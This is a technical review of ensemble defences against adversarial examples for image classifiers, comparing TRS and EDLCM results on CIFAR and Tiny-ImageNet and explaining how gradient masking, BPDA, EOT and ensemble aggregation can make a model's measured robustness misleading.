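The transfer bound in *TRS* gives a guarantee only for models that are smooth and have different gradients, so neither property should achieve much alone. Two published methods train ensembles for both properties. The same 2021 paper introduced TRS (transferability reduced smooth ensemble), and EDLCM followed in 2024. In both methods, the penalty that lowers the members' curvature produced most of the measured robustness, and the penalty that makes the members more diverse added a few points.

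### How TRS trains an ensemble

For every pair of members F and G, TRS adds this penalty to the ordinary losses:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla \ell_F, \nabla \ell_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \delta} \left( \|\nabla \ell_F(\hat{x})\|_2 + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat{x})\|_2 \right)$$

The λ_a term compares the two members' input gradients at the training image. GAL and DEG, the earlier gradient penalties, use the signed cosine, which is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. *TRS* objects that such members contradict each other, since a small change to the image that makes one more confident in the right answer makes the other less confident. Its λ_a term uses the absolute value of the cosine, which is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal.

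The λ_b term is meant to make the members smooth. Training searches for the point x̂ near the image where the members' gradients are longest, and the term penalises their length there. This penalises slope, although β in the theorem limits curvature. The TRS paper justifies the substitution by citing results that bound the smoothness of common networks in terms of the size of their gradients.

A function can still have small gradients and high curvature, or the reverse. For example, a ripple in the loss with an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.01 never has a slope above 0.63, but its curvature reaches about 395. A linear score has no curvature but can be very steep. TRS therefore tests the theorem's limit on gradient length, B, more directly than its limit on curvature, β.

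Limiting the slope protects a member whether or not the ensemble is diverse. If the gradient's length never exceeds B within the attacker's reach, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 can raise the loss by at most 0.55B. The penalty has to cover the whole neighbourhood for this bound to hold, so TRS searches for the steepest point. The search takes six PGD steps, and its radius δ grows steadily during training.

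### What each TRS penalty contributed

The main experiments used three ResNet-20s and white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, with 50 PGD steps and five random starts. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, cosine term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
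| TRS, cosine term and slope penalty at the image only | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS, slope term only | – | – | 13.8% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Gradient diversity alone gave no protection against PGD. The cosine-only ensemble looked robust to FGSM, keeping 56.1% accuracy, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero at half the perturbation budget. The ensemble's gradients at the original images evidently gave FGSM poor attack directions.

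Penalising the slope at the training image raised robust accuracy to 15.7%, and extending the penalty to the image's neighbourhood raised it to 50.5%. These results are good evidence that the loss has to change slowly across the region an attacker can reach, as the theory requires. They are weaker evidence for combining smoothness with diversity, because the comparison at ε = 0.01 doesn't include an ensemble trained with the slope penalty alone.

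*TRS* trained that ensemble but reports its results only at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, the slope term alone gave 13.8%, and adding the cosine term raised this to 15.1%. On MNIST at ε = 0.15, adding the cosine term raised the result from 80.7% to 85.1%. Both differences favour diversity, but *TRS* credits the smoothness term with most of the effect.

They also tried eight settings of the penalty weights and the search radius on MNIST, and robust accuracy under the same attack ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%. Raising only the weight on the cosine term, by a factor of five, lowered robust accuracy from 85.1% to 69.9%. A four-point gain from adding the term is small compared with these differences. They repeated the attacks with ten random seeds and got nearly identical results, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

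The full method's robustness appears genuine at these budgets. Raising the number of PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy at ε = 0.01 only from 50.5% to 50.2%, and APGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 48.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS had 23.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, compared with 11.3% for DVERGE.

However, accuracy falls steeply as the perturbation budget grows. TRS was only 15.1% accurate at ε = 0.02, which is less than two thirds of the usual budget of 8/255. It was also less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, classifying 86.7% correctly, compared with 91.9% for DVERGE and 94.1% for a plain ensemble.

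The TRS ensemble again looked much more robust under transfer attacks. When each image was attacked 18 times at ε = 0.03, using plain ensembles as substitutes, the TRS ensemble withstood every attempt on 65.8% of images, compared with 49.8% for DVERGE and 0.0% for the plain ensemble. As Abdelnabi and Fritz found with their disjoint models, robustness to transfer attacks is little guide to robustness against an attacker who can attack all the members at once.

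### TRS in other hands

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained TRS with ResNet-18s and combined it with their own methods, which clip how much each layer can stretch its input (clipping) and make matching layers respond to different directions (LOTOS). They tested three-member ensembles with transfer attacks:

| Robust accuracy | Neither | Clipping | LOTOS (includes clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|
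| CIFAR-10, without TRS | 30.3% | 35.2% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with TRS | 30.8% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100, without TRS | 15.2% | 18.9% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-100, with TRS | 12.3% | 16.3% | 20.7% |

On its own, TRS made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and did slightly worse than a plain ensemble on CIFAR-100. In the original experiments, by contrast, it raised transfer robustness from zero to 65.8%. The replication used the default settings on a much larger network. On CIFAR-10, TRS lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, compared with more than seven originally, so the default penalties may have been too weak to change those networks much. That explanation fits CIFAR-100 less well, because TRS lowered clean accuracy by almost four points there and still didn't help. The result counts against TRS as an off-the-shelf method, but it doesn't refute the idea behind it.

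TRS and LOTOS together did clearly better on CIFAR-10 than either did alone. LOTOS members shared fewer adversarial examples than clipped members, but each was easier to fool. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* also describes this pattern. Making the members more diverse therefore helps the ensemble only if the benefit of sharing fewer adversarial examples outweighs the members' loss of robustness.

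In *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, Wu, Huang and colleagues looked for a faster way to get the same two properties. With three ResNet-18s, they timed TRS at 4,106 seconds per epoch, compared with 54 seconds for a plain ensemble. They refined the PDD method into Laplace priority dropout (LPD), which takes 80 seconds. LPD does not explicitly penalise gradients, so they measured the gradients after training on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images to see whether the members had become smooth and diverse.

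| Median over images | Plain | ADP | PDD | LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total length of the members' gradients | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.000007 | 0.00000004 |
| Sum of cosines between members | 0.61 | 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 |

Wu and colleagues interpreted the tiny gradients as smoothness and the tiny cosines as diversity, but neither measurement is reliable evidence for this. A very confident model has almost no gradient at an ordinary image, even if its loss is steep a short distance away. The cosines, at around one hundred-billionth, are implausibly small next to the 0.02 or so typical of random directions. Software usually puts a small constant in the denominator of the cosine to avoid dividing by zero, and with gradients this short, that constant probably made the cosines so small.

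### How EDLCM trains an ensemble

Zhao and colleagues presented EDLCM at the 2024 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. They replaced the slope penalty with one on curvature, and they compare how the members' gradients change instead of comparing the gradients themselves. The full training loss is

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m + \alpha L_r + \beta L_g$$

where L_m is the ordinary loss of member m. (This β is only a weight and has nothing to do with the smoothness β.) The curvature term applies CURE's penalty to each member:

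$$L_r = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\| \nabla L_m(x + h g_m) - \nabla L_m(x) \right\|^2$$

As in CURE, g_m is the member's FGSM direction scaled to length 1. The difference between the two gradients, divided by h, estimates the Hessian-vector product H_m g_m.

The diversity term reuses the form of DEG, the penalty that Huang and colleagues applied to gradients, and applies it to these products:

$$L_g = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\langle H_i g_i,\, H_j g_j \rangle}{\|H_i g_i\| \, \|H_j g_j\|}$$

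If two members' gradients grow in the same direction as an attack proceeds, continuing in that direction harms both members at an increasing rate. Separating the products should prevent this.

Zhao and colleagues describe the step h only as sufficiently small. CURE used a step about as long as an attack's perturbation, because a very small one misses the kinks in a ReLU network. A small step still picks up the curvature that comes from the loss function, but a network can reduce that by becoming more confident. If h was tiny, L_r may have controlled much less of the relevant curvature than CURE did.

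### What EDLCM achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s with α = 1 and β = 0.01, and compared them with a plain ensemble, ADP, DEG and PDD. They did not include TRS or DVERGE. APGD was the most damaging of their four white-box attacks on EDLCM in every setting, and it left these accuracies:

| Dataset and ε | Plain | DEG | ADP | PDD | EDLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 32.4% | 1.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 85.4% |
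| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.01 | 5.2% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 17.9% | 27.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 3.3% |

EDLCM did much better than the other methods in most comparisons and lost little accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy on those images was 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.95% and 80.5% for the plain ensemble. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 0.02, PDD did better than EDLCM under both APGD and BIM, although Zhao and colleagues state that EDLCM beat every other method under BIM.

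Nobody seems to have tested EDLCM and TRS side by side. Their published results can only be lined up roughly:

| | TRS | EDLCM |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening penalty | Steepest slope near the image | Change in gradient one step from the image |
| Diversity penalty | Absolute cosine of gradients | Signed cosine of Hessian-vector products |
| Members | Three ResNet-20s | Three ResNet-18s |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 86.7% | 94.7% |
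| CIFAR-10, APGD at 0.01 | 48.8% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-100, APGD at 0.01 | 20.7% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-100, APGD at 0.02 | 4.8% | 11.4% |

EDLCM is ahead in every row with a score, but its ResNet-18 is far larger than a ResNet-20, and larger networks usually do better on both kinds of image. So the table doesn't show that penalising curvature works better than penalising slope.

Zhao and colleagues also trained ensembles with each penalty separately on CIFAR-100:

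| Attack | Plain | Diversity term | Curvature term | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 17.2% | 21.6% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| APGD, ε = 0.01 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 40.1% | 46.7% |
| APGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 11.4% |

Under APGD at ε = 0.01, the curvature term alone accounted for 38 of the 45 points EDLCM gained over the plain ensemble. The diversity term added 0.6 points to a plain ensemble and 6.6 points to a low-curvature one.

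The theory predicts this pattern, since differences between members should matter more once each member is smooth. The pattern could also arise without any such interaction. Attacks on a plain ensemble succeed with perturbations so far below the budget that even a useful improvement might protect almost no images at the full budget. In the low-curvature ensemble, the smallest successful perturbation is close to the budget for many images, so a similar improvement could protect more of them.

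Slightly stronger flattening might have produced the same 6.6 points. Zhao and colleagues do not report results for an ensemble trained with a larger α and without the diversity term, or for repeated training runs. When they used the curvature term alone, five members did better than three or one, with diminishing returns. They attribute the diminishing returns to a lack of diversity, but did not repeat the comparison with the diversity term.

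Training three members with EDLCM on CIFAR-100 takes 596 seconds per epoch, about 26 times as long as the plain ensemble's 23 seconds. PDD takes 46 seconds and DEG takes 259. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, so adversarially training the same three networks would probably take about a third as long as EDLCM, though the paper doesn't include this comparison.

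### The best case for separating curvature

There is a sound argument for making members curve in different directions. Suppose each member's loss has one strongly curved direction, uᵢ, with the same eigenvalue ν, and is straight in every other direction. The Hessian of the members' average loss is then

$$\bar{H} = \frac{\nu}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i u_i^\top$$

If all the uᵢ are the same, the largest eigenvalue of the average is ν, so the ensemble is as curved as one member. If the uᵢ are orthogonal, the largest eigenvalue is ν/M, so averaging three members would cut the largest curvature to a third without making any member flatter.

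The average of the members' losses is always at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction. If the average loss stays below 0.693, the averaged probability of the correct class must be above one half, so the protection also applies to the ensemble's prediction.

The benefit is smaller when the members are already fairly flat, so EDLCM's diversity term adds less the better its curvature term works. For a loss margin of 1 and an average gradient of length 1, the second-order formula behind CURE gives a guaranteed distance of 0.33 when the curvature is 12. Dividing the curvature by three, to 4, raises that distance by half, to 0.50. If the curvature starts at 0.5, dividing it by three raises the distance only from 0.83 to 0.93.

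The cosine also becomes less meaningful as curvature falls. It compares only the directions of H_i g_i and H_j g_j, while the curvature term shrinks both vectors towards zero. Once they are tiny, an attacker gains almost nothing from the curvature they describe, but L_g penalises their alignment just as heavily.

### Why opposition is the wrong target

The best case requires orthogonal curvature directions, but L_g uses the signed cosine, which is lowest when two members' products H_i g_i point in opposite directions. In the example, H_i g_i always lies along uᵢ, so two products can be exactly opposite only if both members curve along the same line and slope in opposite directions along it. The largest eigenvalue of their average Hessian is then ν, the same as for two identical members.

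Opposition can still protect the average in another way, because the two slopes cancel. The table gives the smallest ℓ2 change that raises the average loss by 1 when each of the two members has a slope of 1 along its own curved direction.

| Curvature ν of each member | Identical members | Orthogonal directions | Same line, opposite slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
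| 12 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

When curvature is low, opposite gradients protect better than orthogonal ones. But the average gradient at the original image is then exactly zero, so FGSM and BIM, which both start there, have no direction to follow. There may be an adversarial example only 0.41 away that neither attack would find. So for two members, the diversity term's ideal outcome is a small case of gradient masking.

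Opposed gradients cause a worse problem for ensembles that answer with one randomly chosen member. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, note that PGD on the expected loss follows a weighted sum of the members' gradients. If the gradients cancel, the attack can stop even though a different change to the input would fool one of the members. They warn that methods that push gradients apart, including TRS and GAL, can inflate measured robustness when adapted to randomized ensembles.

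When EDLCM averages three members, their products cannot all point in opposite directions. The sum of the three cosines reaches its minimum of −1.5 when the products lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other. In the example, the largest eigenvalue of the average is then ν/2, compared with ν/3 for orthogonal directions. Using the absolute cosine, as in TRS, would favour the orthogonal directions, which are better because they give the smaller eigenvalue.

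It is unclear how far training moves towards either arrangement. With β = 0.01, going from identical products to the lowest possible sum reduces the training loss by only 0.045, less than half the ordinary loss of one member that is 90% confident in the right answer. Zhao and colleagues published neither the final cosines nor the curvature of their members.

### What the transfer score measures

To check that the members had become more different, Zhao and colleagues defined a transferability success rate (TSR). They attacked each member with PGD, recorded how often each of the other members failed on the resulting examples, and added up those failure rates. With three members, the score ranges from 0 to 200, so half the score is the average failure rate.

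On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, the plain ensemble scored 83.1, DEG 101.5 and EDLCM 43.1. EDLCM also scored lowest at larger budgets. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 0.01, however, DEG scored lower than EDLCM (39.2 versus 43.5), although the paper describes EDLCM's scores as the lowest.

The score can fall even when attacks transfer just as readily. Suppose 80% of the attacks that fool one member also fool another. If PGD fools the first member on every image, the second fails on about 80% of them. If flattening makes the first member harder to attack, so that PGD succeeds on only 40% of images, the second fails on about 32%. The score falls by more than half, although 80% of successful attacks still transfer.

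Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues avoid this by counting only images that both members originally classify correctly and on which the attack fools the member it targets. They make the same criticism of the definition in TRS, which measures how often both members fail and so also depends on how well the attack works. By their measure, clipping made individual members more robust but also raised transfer between them. EDLCM's members could have changed in the same way, and TSR might not have shown it.

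The published figures hint that the ensemble members may not have become less alike. TSR was 48% lower for EDLCM than for the plain ensemble, while the share of images misclassified when PGD attacked the whole ensemble was 57% lower (35.5% versus 82.8%). If the members had also become less alike, TSR would probably have fallen faster than the misclassification rate. This comparison is rough because TSR concerns single members, while the misclassification rate concerns the whole ensemble.

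Zhao and colleagues argue that low transfer improves robustness because the ensemble errs only if at least half its members are fooled. This is not true of an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 55%, 55% and 2% to the correct class, for an average of 37%. If the third member puts its other 98% on a single wrong class and the other two give that class at least 8% each, the wrong class averages at least 38% and the ensemble errs, although only one member was fooled. An attacker can therefore concentrate on whichever member is easiest to make confidently wrong, so low transfer to the others offers less protection than Zhao and colleagues assume.

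### How strong the attacks were

The PGD results in the EDLCM paper are too weak to rely on. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, PGD left the undefended ensemble with 36.2% accuracy, while APGD left it with 2.7%. The 50-step attack in the DVERGE experiments had reduced a plain three-member ensemble to about 1.5% at the same budget. The attacks on EDLCM itself also come out in an odd order:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | FGSM | PGD | BIM | APGD |
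|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 59.5% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 2.7% |
| EDLCM | 75.5% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

PGD normally does at least as much damage as FGSM because it updates its direction at each step, but it did less against EDLCM. Gradient masking can cause this, and so can a poorly configured PGD attack. BIM, which is almost the same attack without the random start, did more damage than PGD to the plain ensemble in all six settings, which suggests that PGD was poorly configured.

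PGD may have been weaker than FGSM here because it often stopped short of the edge of the perturbation budget. Zhao and colleagues do not state their step size or number of steps, so this is a guess, but it fits the numbers. If PGD took ten steps of ε/10 from a random start, as in the ADP experiments, then on a perfectly linear loss it would achieve on average only 75% of the gain that FGSM gets from one full step. A low-curvature ensemble would then look more robust to PGD than to FGSM because its loss is nearly linear.

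APGD found adversarial examples that PGD missed, so its figures are the ones to use. The drop in accuracy from FGSM to APGD is also an indication of curvature. It was 57 points for the plain ensemble and 16 for EDLCM, so EDLCM's loss is evidently much straighter. It is still not as straight as that of the adversarially fine-tuned network in the CURE experiments, which lost only four points between FGSM and 20-step PGD at a larger budget. EDLCM lost about one point of clean accuracy, whereas CURE's ResNet-18 lost nearly 14, which also suggests that EDLCM flattens its members only mildly.

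Mild flattening may be enough at ε = 0.01 but fail at 8/255, which is about three times as large. On CIFAR-100, doubling ε from 0.01 to 0.02 cut accuracy under APGD from 46.7% to 11.4%. The CIFAR-10 tables report no results above ε = 0.01.

The paper's black-box tests used a VGG-16 and a ResNet-34 as substitute models on CIFAR-100. EDLCM did far better than the other ensembles, and Zhao and colleagues report a margin of almost 50% under PGD at ε = 0.02. But these were transfer attacks, which many defences withstand. None of the experiments used an attack designed for EDLCM or a gradient-free attack.

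Several fairly ordinary experiments would settle most of these doubts:

| Open question | Test | Result that would count against EDLCM |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work at the usual budget? | Long APGD runs with restarts at 8/255 | Accuracy close to zero |
| Do its gradients hide adversarial examples? | Square Attack, which uses no gradients | Lower accuracy than under APGD |
| Can one weak member bring down the average? | Attacks that make a single member confidently wrong | Lower accuracy than when attacking the average |
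| Are the members less alike? | Transfer rates among successful attacks only | Rates no lower than in a plain ensemble |
| Does the diversity term earn its place? | A larger α with β = 0, over several training runs | The same accuracy as with both terms |
| Is it worth the computation? | Adversarial training of the same networks for the same time | Higher robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy |

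No one appears to have published a replication of EDLCM or an attempt to break it. Anyone running these tests would first have to rebuild the method from its formulas and guess the value of h, because the paper links to no code.

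## How can a model look robust because its gradients mislead the attacker?

PGD can fail on an image either because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or because the gradients lead it away from one that does, which is called gradient masking. Both failures count the same towards measured robust accuracy, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

Training can produce masking by accident, as when networks trained against one-step attacks learn a jagged loss exactly where those attacks search. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and called the result obfuscated gradients. They found three forms:

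- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a non-differentiable step or a numerically unstable one. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, and the gradient is zero.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use fresh random numbers on every run. The gradient from one run describes a model that the next run won't use.
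- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classifying it. Calculating the gradient multiplies together a factor for each step. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 13,800.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the defenders had chosen.

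| Defence, without adversarial training | Form of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 9% |
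| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | 55% |

The two defences that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

### Getting usable gradients back

Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had replaced the step that shatters the gradients. If a defence cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns the image unchanged. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many iterations of the attack. Using the stand-in to compute the output as well works much worse, because the attack then targets a different model.

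Against randomness, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the model's average behaviour. If t is the random transformation, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

so an attacker can run the model several times, average the gradients and step in that direction. Averaging k independent runs reduces the random part of the gradient by a factor of √k and keeps the part common to all runs. Ten runs per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in the network.

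When a defence cleans up the image in a long loop, the attacker can sometimes search over a different variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting image unchanged. The gradient calculation can then skip the loop. BPDA can also bypass the loop, and researchers used it to break PixelDefend.

### Masking and curvature

A very rough loss surface can defeat gradient search even when adversarial examples are everywhere. The clearest case is k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to make gradients useless. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values it keeps, so the output jumps.

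Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss for input changes of up to 0.1% of the pixel range and found two roughly flat regions separated by a jump. The gradient describes only the small plateau around the current point, so it does not reflect the jumps. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

They then estimated the average gradient over a wider region by sampling 20,000 random points around the image at each step. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary version of the defence from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done far better. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training also made it less effective, giving 30% accuracy, well below adversarial training by itself. If the attack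 used in training is too weak to find adversarial examples, the model doesn't learn to resist them.

Real low curvature, by contrast, makes evaluation easier. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input x, and let γ be the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation at x anywhere within the budget ε, which is the quantity Qin's group penalised. No permitted change can raise the loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and one FGSM step reaches at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the worst case. If γ is 0.05, no attack within the budget can raise the loss more than 0.1 above the level FGSM reaches.

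This reassurance holds only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole region. CURE and EDLCM penalise only the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient one step h away, in the direction that raises the loss. That penalty can be small even if the loss is steep elsewhere in the region.

The table's example is a two-class model with a single input. The loss starts at 0.30, and the model makes a mistake once the loss exceeds 0.693. Distances are in units of h, and the attacker can move up to 2 units in either direction. In every row, the slope is the same (0.1) at the starting point and at +1, so the penalty is zero.

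| Shape of the loss | Loss at −2 | Loss at +2 | PGD from the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 0.1 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.50 | Fails, and no adversarial example exists |
| Rises with a slope of 2 beyond +1.5 | 0.10 | 1.45 | Succeeds |
| Rises with a slope of 2 going left beyond −1.5 | 1.15 | 0.50 | Fails, but an adversarial example exists |

In the middle row, the attack finds a weakness that the penalty misses. The last row shows gradient masking. The gradient points right, so PGD follows it to +2 and stops at a loss of 0.50, although the model fails at −2.

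Random starting points help here because one in eight lands to the left of −1.5, where the gradient points towards the mistake. Ten starts find the mistake 74% of the time. In an image with 3,072 values, the useful starting region may be a far smaller share of the permitted changes. In both dangerous rows, γ is about 1, so a penalty on γ could catch them, but only if the search for the worst departure finds the steep part.

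A very small h makes the check even weaker. If the loss consists of plateaus and jumps, a short step usually stays on one plateau, where the slope hardly changes. The penalty would then be close to zero for a defence like k-winners-take-all. This is a concern for EDLCM, whose value of h is unknown.

### How ensembles can mask gradients

Combining models creates further ways for an attack to fail. For example, opposing gradients can cancel when averaged, and EDLCM's diversity term could cause this.

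The average gradient can also be nonzero but point in a direction that fools no member. Suppose an ensemble answers each query with one of two linear members, chosen at random. Each has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, the gradients are orthogonal, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2. Moving along the diagonal between the gradients lowers both margins by 0.85, which fools neither member. Moving along one gradient lowers that member's margin by 1.2, which fools it, so the ensemble errs half the time. PGD on the average cross-entropy loss follows the diagonal, because the average loss is higher there (0.62 compared with 0.56). The ensemble therefore looks perfectly robust, even though PGD has maximised its objective correctly.

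Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for randomised ensembles of linear classifiers, PGD on the expected loss behaves like PGD on an auxiliary classifier, a weighted mixture of the members that may not itself belong to the ensemble. The attack can therefore miss an adversarial example that would fool one of the members. More computation doesn't necessarily help. In their tests, ten random restarts produced a higher expected loss than one but fooled slightly fewer images.

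Diversity may make an ensemble more likely to look robust for this reason. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), ordinary PGD without EOT broke a randomised ensemble of conventionally trained models with the same architecture, because the adversarial examples worked on every member. A randomised ensemble of more diverse models withstood the same attack, but AutoAttack was very effective against it. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu) reports that leading attacks substantially overestimate the robustness of ensembles trained to reduce transfer between members.

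When an ensemble averages probabilities, a very confident, or saturated, member contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With two classes, its contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the member's probability for the correct class. This factor is 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.000001 at 99.9999%.

If two of the three members are that confident and the third gives the correct class a probability of 70%, the attack follows the third member's gradient almost exclusively. Fooling that member completely still leaves the average at about 67%, so the ensemble answers correctly. Even when the fooled member's probability has fallen to 0.1%, its factor is still a thousand times larger than those of the other two, so the attack keeps targeting that member.

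Rounding can make matters worse by reducing the gradient to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can happen once the correct class's raw score leads by about 17, because its probability can then round to exactly 100%. Tramèr and colleagues examined a single-network defence whose top score was near 0 and whose other scores were all near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no decisions, let an attack reduce the network's accuracy from 24% to 18%. The members of the ensembles trained with LPD had almost no gradient at the test images, so the apparent robustness of those ensembles is suspect for the same reason.

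**Attacking the wrong average.** An attacker can avoid saturation by averaging the raw scores, or logits, instead of the probabilities. That changes the target, though, because the two averages can disagree:

| Correct class's lead in raw score, by member | Average lead | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| +8, −1.5, −1.5 | +1.7 (right) | 45% (wrong) |
| −8, +1.5, +1.5 | −1.7 (wrong) | 55% (right) |

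An attack on the averaged logits could end in the second pattern, where one member is extremely wrong but the real ensemble is still right. The evaluator would then count the image as robust. In the first pattern, the attack has already fooled the real ensemble, but its objective doesn't reflect this.

The quantity an attacker averages matters for randomised ensembles too. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the members' probabilities as a stronger attack than averaging their losses. An attack can succeed even if its average doesn't exactly match how the ensemble makes its decision. Tramèr and colleagues broke EMPIR, which takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision, by attacking the average of its members' probabilities.

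**Aggregation rules that block gradients.** Some ensembles combine their members' outputs in a way that makes the gradient unreliable, even if every member is smooth. Tramèr and colleagues found an unintentional case in an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each member predicts one digit of a code for the class. The software mapped each output to a value between 0 and 1, took logarithms, converted the results to probabilities and took logarithms again to compute the loss. These steps were so numerically unstable that they made the gradients unreliable, so Tramèr and colleagues left out the unnecessary ones in their attack.

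*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate rule called CrossMax. The ensemble consists of classifiers attached to different layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from its other scores, then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class, and reports the third-highest value for each class. Sorting lets the gradient pass through only the selected value and the maxima subtracted from it, and the selection changes with the image.

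They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that version, and used them against the real defence. This cut its measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.0% to 32.6%, before they added EOT and other improvements to the attack. If CrossMax itself had made the model robust, examples computed without it should not have worked so well.

### Imbalanced gradients

Gradients can also mislead the attacker when nothing blocks them. Many attacks maximise the margin loss z_max − z_y, where z_y is the raw score of the correct class and z_max is the highest score of any wrong class. The attack can succeed by lowering z_y or raising z_max. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that one of the two terms sometimes dominates the gradient and leads the attack in a poor direction.

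They illustrate this with a single input that the attacker can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right quickly lowers the correct class's score, z_y, so the combined gradient points right, but the model is still correct at +2. Moving left raises the wrong class's score until the model misclassifies the input. They saw similar masking in a real network, whose loss was flat in the direction that lowered z_y and rose sharply in the opposite direction.

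The margin decomposition attack uses its first 20 steps to optimise one term of the margin alone and the remaining 80 to optimise the full margin. It alternates between the terms from one restart to the next. Of 17 adversarially trained defences, six had robust accuracy more than two percentage points lower under this attack than under the best earlier single attack. For one of them, adversarial interpolation training, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 73.1% under PGD and 45.1% under margin decomposition.

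One cause appears to be label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct class less than 100% and to spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, label smoothing | 48.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 56.9% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
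| Adversarial, label smoothing | 59.1% | 51.2% | 44.5% |

Label smoothing seemed to add almost six points to adversarial training under PGD, but the stronger attack found no improvement.

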